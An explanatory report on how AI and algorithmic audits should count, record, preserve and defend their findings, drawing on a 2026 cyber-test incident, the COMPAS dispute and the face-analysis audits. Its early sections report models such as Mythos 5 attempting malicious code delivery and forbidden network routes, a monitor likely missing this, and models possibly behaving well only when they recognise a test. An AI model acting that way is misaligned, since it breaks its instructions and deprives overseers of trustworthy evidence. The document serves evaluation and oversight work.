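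For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 runs. A model that misbehaves on average once in 200 runs has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without misbehaving. If a company gave that model 10,000 similar tasks, it should expect about 50 attacks.

By the same arithmetic, the order of the best models means little. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% is one run in 300, which gives an upper bound of about 1.6%. The difference between that one run and Opus 5.5's zero could easily be due to chance, but the gap between either model and Mythos 5, at 60%, is far too large to be.

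The formula assumes independent runs, and these weren't fully independent. The 300 runs consisted of 100 scenarios repeated three times. If a model behaved the same way in all three repeats of every scenario, there would be only 100 independent results and the bound would be 3%. The actual bound is somewhere between 1% and 3%. An auditor planning 300 runs therefore learns more about the overall rate from 300 different scenarios than from 100 scenarios run three times. The runs also shared a simulator and a classifier, both based on Opus 5, so a blind spot in that model could have affected every result.

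A larger sample doesn't help if the runs differ from real use. Suppose Opus 5.5 recognised the test in 240 of its 300 runs and behaved well only for that reason. Only the other 60 would be informative, and the bound would be 5%. A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and a model that believes this may attack more readily than it would on the real internet. Each scenario also began with a list of failed attempts, which may have made the models more likely to take a drastic approach than they would be in ordinary work.

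### What an audit record must hold

Each item in the table is something a second auditor would need in order to check a finding about the July incident or the later replays.

| Part of the record | Why this case needed it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's simulated runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, so the name "Mythos" is not enough. |
| Instructions | In some July runs, the instructions put a network off limits that the model needed for the intended solution. |
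| Tools and permissions | The models had internet access, and nobody had explicitly told them what they must not do with it. |
| Full transcripts | Some summaries of the models' reasoning contained refusals that probably came from the summarising model. |
| Sampling settings | GPT-5.5 ran at a different reasoning setting from the other models. |
| Time stamps | Data transfers revealed the incident, and an investigator needs times to match them to a model's commands. |
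| Exclusions | AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay analysis because the model so often suspected a simulation. |
| Reasoning from evidence to finding | "Continued attacking" covers preparation as well as completed attacks. |

The instructions matter because they affect who is at fault. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with the faulty instructions. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the model ignores rules. The instructions show that it also had an impossible task. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI itself listed five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards.

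The full transcript matters because someone else has chosen what to leave out of any shorter version. Companies often give outsiders a summary of a model's reasoning, written by a second model. In AISI's replays with summarised reasoning, 15% to 45% of transcripts contained a refusal to continue, depending on the model. The July transcript also contained one. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the summarising model, which was refusing to summarise. An auditor with only the summary might have reported that Mythos 5 objected to the attack and then carried on.

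Keeping only the transcripts that an automated monitor flags would be worse, because the record would lack the most misleading ones. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

Sampling settings control how a model produces its answers, including how much randomness it uses and how long it reasons. Because of the randomness, a second auditor who copies every setting will get a different transcript but should get a similar rate over many runs. The record should also state how each run ended. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs in the broader test, so its 8% rate might have been higher if it had finished them.

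AISI handled its exclusion of GPT-6 Astra well. It gave the reason beside each affected result and put the model's figures in an appendix, so readers who disagree with the exclusion can see how it affects the results.

### Proof that nobody has changed the record

A developer who disputes a finding may suggest that the auditor edited or lost part of the evidence. A file hash, which is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, helps to answer that. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code as the original.

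Suppose an auditor calculates a hash for each of 122 transcripts as soon as the run ends, and sends the list to the developer and to an outside body the same day. The hashes reveal practically nothing about the transcripts, so the auditor can share them without breaching confidentiality. If the developer challenges run 57 six months later, anyone who holds the file can recalculate its hash and compare it with the one on the list. If the auditor can produce only 121 transcripts, the list shows that one is missing.

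A hash can't show that the file was accurate to begin with. If a faulty logging program dropped every tenth message, the hash would still match the incomplete file. An auditor also needs a chain of custody, a dated log of everyone who held or altered the evidence and what they did to it, like the one police keep for a weapon. For a case like the July incident, the log would name the person who exported the transcripts, the person who removed the sensitive details and everyone who received a copy. An edited copy has a different hash from the original, so the log should link the two and describe the kind of material the editor removed.

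Financial auditors already work under rules of this kind. The PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, AS 1215, requires that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit be able to understand from the file what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The reader must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The file must include evidence on significant matters that contradicts the final conclusion. In 2024 the PCAOB shortened the deadline for completing the file from 45 days after the report's release to 14. After the deadline, auditors may not delete anything, and they must mark each addition with a date, a name and a reason. They must keep the file for seven years.

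AISI's published report would pass much of the experienced-auditor test. It includes the system prompt, the edited summary with each clarification marked, and the number of runs, and it explains why 14 of the 15 kinds of argument are invalid. But an outsider can't use it to repeat the main experiment, which requires the original transcript and a version of Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off. A fairer test for frontier audits would be whether an experienced evaluator with the same access could check the work, which METR is in a position to try.

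The deadline and the ban on deletion would apply to AI audits almost unchanged and would add little work or expense. Seven years of storage is harder to justify for transcripts that contain private conversations or instructions for an attack. An auditor could keep those for a shorter period and retain the hashes and the reasoning for seven years, but once the transcripts were deleted, readers could no longer check the finding against the original text.

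### How evidence disappears

An AI auditor can reread an old transcript, but testing a new explanation for it requires access to the model that produced it. AISI could run its replays only because Mythos 5 was still available. If Anthropic had retired the model in September, AISI would still have had the July transcript but could not have run the experiment with 16 clarifications.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. During the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, someone who tested ChatGPT three times in a week could have used three different systems. An auditor's contract should therefore require the developer to keep the tested version available for a fixed period after the report and to give notice of any change.

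The developer also holds records that the auditor may never see. When an evaluator sends a prompt over the internet, the evaluator sees only the response, while the developer's logs show which version of the model answered, which filters were active and the model's full reasoning. It's safest to ask for copies of these logs during the test, before a dispute gives the developer a reason to refuse.

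Confidentiality makes checking harder even inside the auditor's organisation. Under the policy METR described in February 2026, information falls into six levels, from public to internally siloed. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model produces. They work from a secret copy of METR's code. This secrecy is justified because a leak could end METR's access and expose a company's plans. But it prevents most of METR's staff from checking their colleagues' work on such a model, and if the few researchers with access leave, somebody still has to be able to find out years later which model "playful-panda" was. The record should include a sealed list that matches codenames to exact versions, along with the secret copy of the code.

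Some of the same precautions protect evidence. METR restricts each transcript to authorised researchers and collects logs from most of its platforms to detect unauthorised access. Together, these measures provide much of what a chain of custody requires. AISI's arrangement with Anthropic, which gives a few people full transcripts and more people edited ones, seems a good compromise. The auditor and developer usually decide separately what the public may read, when they negotiate redactions.

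The most abrupt threat is that the company cuts the auditor off. Ad Observer, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also ended their access to its advertising archive. It said a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy. An official at the commission replied that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The researchers still had what the volunteers had sent, but they could no longer compare it with Facebook's records.

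Auditors who expect such treatment collect evidence without the company's help. The tool survey by Ojewale and colleagues found over three times as many tools for collecting evidence this way as for controlled access to a developer's systems. But browser extensions are little use for studying a model that only the company's staff can run.

Developers can also withhold access without punishing anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The release came five weeks after AISI disclosed the incident, but the timing doesn't show that the disclosure caused Anthropic's decision, and AISI's October results include Mythos 5.1. Still, an evaluator without access to a new model can't tell whether the developer has fixed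 an old problem. Even generous access can be temporary. In September Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts and confidential conversations with staff about Anthropic's own incidents, but the agreement initially ran for eight weeks. An auditor with temporary access should settle at the start which records it may keep when the agreement ends.

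## Answering a rebuttal about the measure: the COMPAS risk score

A complete audit record lets a second auditor check that the first one counted correctly, but the developer can still object that the auditor counted the wrong thing. The best-known dispute of this kind is about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that the score was equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Both sides used the same data, and most of their figures were right.

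COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, using criminal records and a questionnaire that doesn't ask about race. Northpointe kept the exact formula secret, so ProPublica compared the scores with what the defendants went on to do.

### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because that is when the county mainly uses the score. It matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. It counted defendants as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period given in Northpointe's user guide. For the main comparison, ProPublica used 7,214 people and treated everyone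 with a medium or high score (5 or above) as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

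The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who were rated higher risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who were rated low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated higher risk who did reoffend. For Black defendants, the FPR is 805 out of 1,795, the FNR is 532 out of 1,901, and the PPV is 1,369 out of 2,174.

ProPublica's story was mainly about the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

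### Northpointe's rebuttal and ProPublica's reply

Northpointe argued in a 37-page critique that a judge who sees a higher-risk rating wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that defendants with that rating reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. The company considered the unequal error rates a natural result of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores.

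Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers outside the company, reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They reanalysed ProPublica's data using accepted standards for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests. Among defendants with low scores, 29% of white people and 35% of Black people reoffended. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. A given score therefore meant roughly the same thing for both groups, and the researchers found no evidence of bias. They also objected that ProPublica had merged three risk categories into two.

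ProPublica wrote two replies, one for general readers and one that went point by point. In the first, it accepted that Black defendants as a group were more likely to be arrested again, but argued that a score can look fair to a judge and unfair to a defendant. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica much the same.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the objection about categories by counting only high scores as higher risk. The false positive rates then fall to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them increases. Flores and colleagues got nearly the same rates (14% and 5%) in their reanalysis, although they presented them as a reason to doubt ProPublica's conclusion. ProPublica also admitted that four of the 10,985 defendants in one analysis had overlapping time periods, and explained that removing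 them would change nothing.

Both replies contain mistakes of their own. The general one states that 45% of Black defendants with a higher-risk rating were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those are percentages of the defendants who didn't reoffend. Among defendants with a higher-risk rating, 37% of the Black defendants and 41% of the white ones didn't reoffend, so misclassification was slightly more common among the white defendants. The technical reply states that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but ProPublica's own table gives 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. ProPublica had relied on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and hadn't accounted for Black defendants' higher starting odds.

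These mistakes don't invalidate the original finding, but they made the reply easy to criticize. An auditor should have someone check a reply as carefully as the report it defends.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked out how the measures are related. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly gives a higher-risk rating to pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. Since PPV is the true positives' share of all higher-risk ratings, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true one. The number of false positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

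FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for each of two groups of 3,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 1,500 people reoffend, and the score rates 975 of them higher-risk. For 60% of the higher-risk ratings to be right, there must be 1,625 of them, of which 650 are wrong. The false positive rate is 650 out of the 1,500 people who didn't reoffend, or 0.43. In the second group the base rate is 0.4, so 1,200 people reoffend, and the score rates 780 of them higher-risk. That requires 1,300 higher-risk ratings, of which 520 are wrong. Since 1,800 people in this group didn't reoffend, the false positive rate is 0.29.

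Both groups are treated the same in this example, so the gap comes entirely from their different base rates. A better formula could remove it only by producing no false positives. The base rates in the Broward County data were 51% and 39%, so Northpointe was right that a score with equal predictive values had to have at least one error rate that differed between the groups.

However, the identity doesn't require a gap as large as the one ProPublica found. With the same PPV and FNR for both groups, those base rates would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

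### What the algebra leaves open

A designer can decide which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculated that if Northpointe kept the predictive values equal and lowered the Black false positive rate to match the white one, the share of Black reoffenders rated low risk (the false negative rate) would rise to about 70%. The designer could instead make both error rates equal across groups and let the predictive values differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases. In the example with two groups, setting both error rates at 35% for both groups would give predictive values of 65% and 55%, so a judge would see the same label on two defendants whose chances of reoffending differed by ten percentage points.

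Which of these is worse depends on what happens to people with a higher-risk rating. If a county jailed them for 60 days and released everyone else, then at Broward County's false positive rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend about 13 more days in jail on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended (60 × 0.214). But if the rating got people a place in a drug treatment programme, a false positive would do little harm, and white reoffenders would have more reason to complain, because the score rated nearly half of them lower-risk.

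Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. An auditor can't avoid choosing between measures by adding more of them, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. Approximate fairness is still possible, but it loses some predictive power, and the loss grows as the groups' base rates move apart. For a score that helps decide who stays in jail before trial, the false positive rate seems a good choice of main measure, since it concerns the people with the most to lose from a mistake. ProPublica would still have been less open to rebuttal if the table in its story had also shown the predictive values, which appeared only in its account of the method.

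### The data error that the critics missed

Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the largest problem with the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted defendants by the date of their assessment. The court records ended in early April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped the people assessed after that date who hadn't reoffended, but kept 998 who had.

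Without those 998 people, the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Among people rated higher-risk, the share who reoffended falls from 61% to 52%. False positive rates don't change, because ProPublica calculated them only from people who didn't reoffend, and false negative rates barely change. The main finding therefore holds, but the predictive values Northpointe relied on fall to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants.

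Both sides have a more basic problem, which is that their data record arrests, and many people who commit crimes are never caught. In 2015 the police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes across the United States, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the base rates and all the measures that depend on who reoffended are wrong, and recalculating them from the Broward County records can't correct them.

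### Kinds of rebuttal and how to prepare for them

Developers tend to raise a few kinds of objections, and each calls for different preparation. Amazon later raised several of them against audits of its face-analysis software.

| Objection | Example from COMPAS | What the auditor can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Four defendants had overlapping time periods | Data and code that others can check |
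| Wrong version | A 2018 study described the risk score as using 137 inputs | The developer's written confirmation of what the auditor is testing |
| Wrong setting | Northpointe designed the score for people on probation, but ProPublica studied people awaiting trial | Evidence of how customers really use the system |
| Wrong measure | ProPublica should have compared predictive values | Criteria fixed in advance, and results on the rival measure |
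| Right result, but harmless | The errors were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice | An account of what the errors do to the people affected |

ProPublica prepared best for objections about data by publishing its data and calculations. This allowed Flores and colleagues to challenge its analysis within months and Barenstein to correct it three years later. A frontier auditor who can't publish sensitive transcripts can still give them to a second auditor.

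Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, objected that the 2018 study had misidentified the risk model. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* said that most of the 137 questionnaire items measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The objection may well be correct, but the company bears some of the responsibility because keeping its formula secret made the mistake easy to make. An auditor can avoid this argument by sending the developer a short description of the system before testing begins and asking it to confirm or correct each line.

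Flores and colleagues raised the objection about the setting. ProPublica had a good answer, since Broward County uses the score before trial. Even if the county shouldn't, the score affects defendants in the same way, and the objection only shifts some of the blame from the company to its customer.

Answering the objection that errors are harmless requires evidence about consequences. ProPublica had some from a Wisconsin case in which the prosecutor, as part of a plea deal, recommended a year in jail for Paul Zilly. A judge who had seen Zilly's high score overturned the deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said it would probably have been that long without COMPAS. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the score could affect a sentence.

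Objections to the measure are the hardest to answer after the results are out, because any defence of the measure can look like an excuse. Researchers usually guard against this by pre-registering their study, which means recording their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration for frontier audits. ProPublica had a precedent for its error tables in a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, but it doesn't report having committed to the tables in advance. If it had made that commitment, Northpointe could not have suspected it of choosing the measure that made COMPAS look worst. Northpointe could also have argued for predictive values before either side knew which measure would favour it.

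Pre-registration doesn't make a measure right, and in an AI audit it carries the risk that a developer who knows the criteria early will adjust the model to meet them. The auditor can reduce that risk by agreeing on the general measures openly and depositing the exact questions with an outside body until the test is over. The auditor should still be free to report unexpected findings, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update, as long as the report labels them as unplanned.

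### A fair procedure, tried on COMPAS

Brundage and colleagues also describe how auditors should handle objections to a draft. At defined points, the company may correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor documents these responses and, where appropriate, includes them in the final record, so that readers can see the company's objections and what the auditor did about them. Unresolved disputes go to a further stage, such as arbitration, which shouldn't significantly delay the audit.

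This would have improved the COMPAS dispute in some ways. Northpointe could have pointed out the four overlapping cases before publication. Readers of the main story would have seen the argument about predictive values beside ProPublica's answer, instead of one general sentence from the company's letter rejecting the analysis.

But a company's right to correct facts might not have exposed the error with the 998 reoffenders. Correcting it lowers the predictive value from 61% to 52%, so Northpointe would have had little reason to mention it. Companies are likely to look hardest for mistakes that hurt them, so an auditor needs a reviewer who works for neither side to catch the others.

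An arbitrator could have ruled that ProPublica's sentence about white defendants with higher scores was false, or that the four cases didn't matter, but would have had no agreed standard for deciding whether the false positive rate was the right measure of fairness. If arbitrators could strike out a finding because they preferred another measure, a company could use the procedure to remove an accurate result. It would be safer to limit them to factual disputes and to whether the auditor followed the registered plan. In a claim like ProPublica's, an auditor can help by separating the finding that an arbitrator can check ("The false positive rates were 44.9% and 23.5%") from the judgment that the auditor gives reasons for ("the score is biased").

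The procedure protects the company better than it protects a finding. Brundage and colleagues want it not to delay the audit, but they set no deadlines, and a company that expects bad publicity benefits from every week the dispute continues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits of research contributions inside AI organisations, has a better rule. If the contributors or their managers appeal against a finding, a review board examines the evidence, including notes or a recording of the audit, and may send in a second team. Any restrictions the audit imposed normally stay in force during the appeal, so the organisation gains little by prolonging it. A voluntary audit of a frontier developer usually imposes no restrictions, but the auditor could similarly discourage delay by publishing on a fixed date and marking the disputed findings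 as under appeal.

Under both proposals, only the audited party can object. If an auditor had checked only predictive values and cleared COMPAS, Northpointe would have had no reason to appeal, and the defendants could not have done so. A fairer procedure would let affected people, or another auditor, challenge a favourable finding on the same terms. The auditor should also publish a list of every change made to the draft at the company's request, so that readers can tell whether the company corrected a number or softened a conclusion. But readers can weigh a documented objection only if they can see enough of the evidence, which was a difficulty in METR's dispute with Anthropic over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

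### Too little or too much of a model's ability

Auditors of frontier models often face objections about elicitation, the methods used to get a model to show what it can do. These include the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and whether safeguards are on. If an auditor finds little dangerous ability, critics can argue that a more skilled tester would have found more, and if the auditor finds a lot, the developer can argue that no ordinary user would go to such lengths.

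The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test of July 2026 was open to both objections. The models ran with safeguards off and internet access on, so the test could elicit more capability than a customer would ever see. But the instructions in some runs wrongly put a network the models needed off limits, so a model that obeyed them would probably have failed and looked less capable than it was.

The objection about safeguards concerns the setting, and whether it succeeds depends on the claim. Turning the safeguards off was correct if the institute wanted to know what the models could do for someone who had got round them, but the objection would have been fair if it had used the same results to describe the risk from ordinary customers. The faulty instructions are closer to a problem of wrong data. Those runs can't serve as a measure of ability, whatever their purpose, so the remedy is to correct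 the instructions and repeat the runs.

Elicitation can also lead to a dispute about the measure, much like the one over COMPAS. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer who reports 10% and an auditor who reports 65% may be describing the same transcripts. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one if the first failure triggers an alarm. An auditor who chooses between them after seeing the results will look biased, so the registered plan should specify which to use, and the report should include both figures.

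Brundage and colleagues write that elicitation should be sufficient to reveal a model's true capabilities, and that auditors should be free to decide how to do it. This mainly guards against drawing out too little. To prepare for complaints that it drew out too little or too much, an auditor could invite the developer to submit its own best instructions and tools before the test, run the model with those as well as with the auditor's, and report the results separately. A developer who declined would have little basis for complaining afterwards that the auditor had used the model badly. To answer a complaint that it had drawn out too much, the auditor could add a third set of runs with the safeguards on and the tools that paying customers get.

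## Publishing, rebuttal and retest: the audits of commercial face analysis

The auditors of commercial face-analysis software ran their test twice, the second time after the companies had seen the first results and changed their products. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++, sold them as a service to other businesses. All three products made by far the most mistakes on women with darker skin. Fifteen months after the first test, the same three did much better, but two products that the first audit hadn't covered did badly.

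### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing collections of test photographs and found that 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first collection. Getting 35% of them wrong would add only 1.5 percentage points to a product's overall error rate, so a company could easily miss the problem or ignore it.

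They therefore built their own test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and together their members have a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist gave each face one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers grouped the types into lighter and darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and cover many skin tones. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, with two categories because the products used two.

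The most important choice was to split the results by gender and skin type together. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Splitting by gender or skin type alone would have made the highest error rate look about half as large.

The study's best-known figures are error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the first comes from IBM's product and the second from Face++'s. IBM's product had the widest gap between the two groups, with error rates of 34.7% and 0.3%. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time.

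The photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, so a company could have blamed image quality for the results. Buolamwini and Gebru anticipated this objection by repeating the analysis on South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and of high quality. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's product making no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but getting 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong.

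### Fifty-two days' notice

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with company names removed. *The New York Times* reported the results, with the names, on 9 February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) compares this to the way security researchers report a software flaw. They tell the company privately, give it time to respond, and then publish the flaw even if the company hasn't fixed it.

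IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, at about the time Buolamwini presented the study at a conference. She included IBM's own test of the new version alongside her findings in the public release. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ 190. Microsoft and IBM both referred to the study when they announced their updates and stressed better training data. Raji and Buolamwini found Face++ the least responsive of the three, but they looked only at sources in English. An IBM representative later described "a very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019).

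IBM's test is a good reason not to let a company evaluate its own fixes. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a reconstruction of the test set, but Raji and Buolamwini later measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas the auditors counted every face the software detected.

Both figures could describe the same software. Suppose it judges 100 women, gets 17 wrong, and is less than 99% confident about 42, including 15 of the 17 it got wrong. Leaving out those 42 gives two mistakes in 58, or 3.4%. But a customer who applied that rule would have no answer for 42 of the 100 women. A company that reports errors only above a confidence threshold should therefore also report how many people it left out of each group.

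### What the retest showed

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same photographs and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
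| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

The three companies in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The test set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Overall accuracy also improved for all three companies. Still, every product did worst on darker-skinned women, and IBM's misclassified about one in six of them.

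The retest doesn't establish that public naming caused the repairs. The companies named in the first audit improved and the others, Amazon and Kairos, lagged behind, but nobody tested those two in 2017. If Kairos had misclassified 42% of darker-skinned women then, it would have improved by as much as Microsoft without being named. The companies also weren't chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police used its software, and Kairos because it had spoken publicly about the first study.

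The better evidence is that Microsoft and IBM cited the study in their own announcements. They might have updated their products anyway, but probably not with such large gains for precisely this group. It is harder to tell which of the auditors' actions had the effect, because they warned the companies privately, named them publicly and listed competitors side by side, and press coverage added to the pressure. IBM had its new version ready within about two weeks of the first article, so it must have done much of the work before the public reaction. This suggests a private warning with a publication date can be enough to get a company started. Awareness alone may achieve less, since Kairos also knew about the problem and its product still had an error rate of 22.5%, though this is only one company.

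To measure the effect of naming companies, an auditor would need to test perhaps 20, name ten at random and retest all 20. The auditor would have to withhold the other ten companies' results from their customers for months, which is hard to justify if the products can hurt people.

METR avoided naming competitors side by side in its report on four AI companies. Buolamwini and Gebru could do so because anyone could buy access to the products, so no company could retaliate by withdrawing from the audit. Auditors of publicly available frontier models are in the same position, but a company can withdraw from an audit of its internal models.

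### Amazon's objections

Amazon replied the day after the retest made the news. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, called the research misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He made three main objections to the test and offered Amazon's own results.

**Facial analysis and facial recognition.** Amazon's Rekognition has one feature that describes a face (a smile, glasses, gender) and another that matches a face to a particular person. The auditors tested the first, but the public was worried about police using the second. *Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, supported Amazon on this distinction and criticised journalists for confusing the two features.

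The objection is right that a 31% error rate in guessing gender doesn't show how often Rekognition would match an innocent person to a suspect, and the researchers had invited confusion by writing that they aimed to expose problems in "facial recognition products". But the objection doesn't rebut the finding, because Amazon was selling the gender feature too. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search.

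Later evidence suggests that the worry about matching was reasonable. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. In checks of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. That result may not apply to Rekognition, which Amazon said nobody could download for testing outside its own systems.

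Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer. Wood complained that the auditors hadn't stated which confidence threshold they used, and wrote that police should accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. The complaint about reporting is fair, and Raji and Buolamwini later wrote that future audits need to consider how results vary with the threshold. But the 99% advice was for police identifying people, so it doesn't show that the auditors used the wrong threshold for guessing gender.

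It also didn't describe what the police were doing. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then the only police force known to use Rekognition, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Its system returned the five most likely matches, however low their scores, and Amazon had helped the office design its use of the software, according to *About Face* by POGO, a group that monitors the US government. The office later said that it used the matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

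Amazon's advice hadn't been consistent either. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a database of criminal suspects, and Amazon objected that the test used the default threshold of 80%. *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (Route Fifty, 2018) reported that a spokesperson then recommended 95% or higher for police, while Wood recommended 99%. An auditor who has to choose one setting should use the one customers use, and if customers ignore the manual, the auditor should report that as a finding.

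Amazon objected that the audit had tested an old version of Rekognition. It had updated the software in November 2018, three months after the test and about two months before the results came out. This is the best of the three objections. The finding was accurate for the August version, but a reader in January would have wanted to know about the version then on sale. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions and asked how many had switched. That was a good question that only Amazon could answer, but the auditors could have rerun the test before publishing. Running 1,270 photographs through each of five products would have been a small job.

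Amazon also described a test of the new version on 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found no significant difference between the groups in the accuracy of gender classification. This result deserves to be taken seriously, because software that was still wrong about 31% of African American women would have made about 310 mistakes among the 1,000 tested. Either the update had fixed most of the problem, or Amazon's test differed from the audit in some way that mattered, such as the photographs, the threshold or the skin tones within each group. Nobody outside Amazon could tell which, because the company published neither the photographs nor the results for each group.

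A second result in the same post is much weaker. Amazon compared parliamentarians' photographs with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold, but a program that never declared a match would also produce no false ones. Amazon didn't report how many true matches the threshold excluded, or whether it excluded more for some groups than for others.

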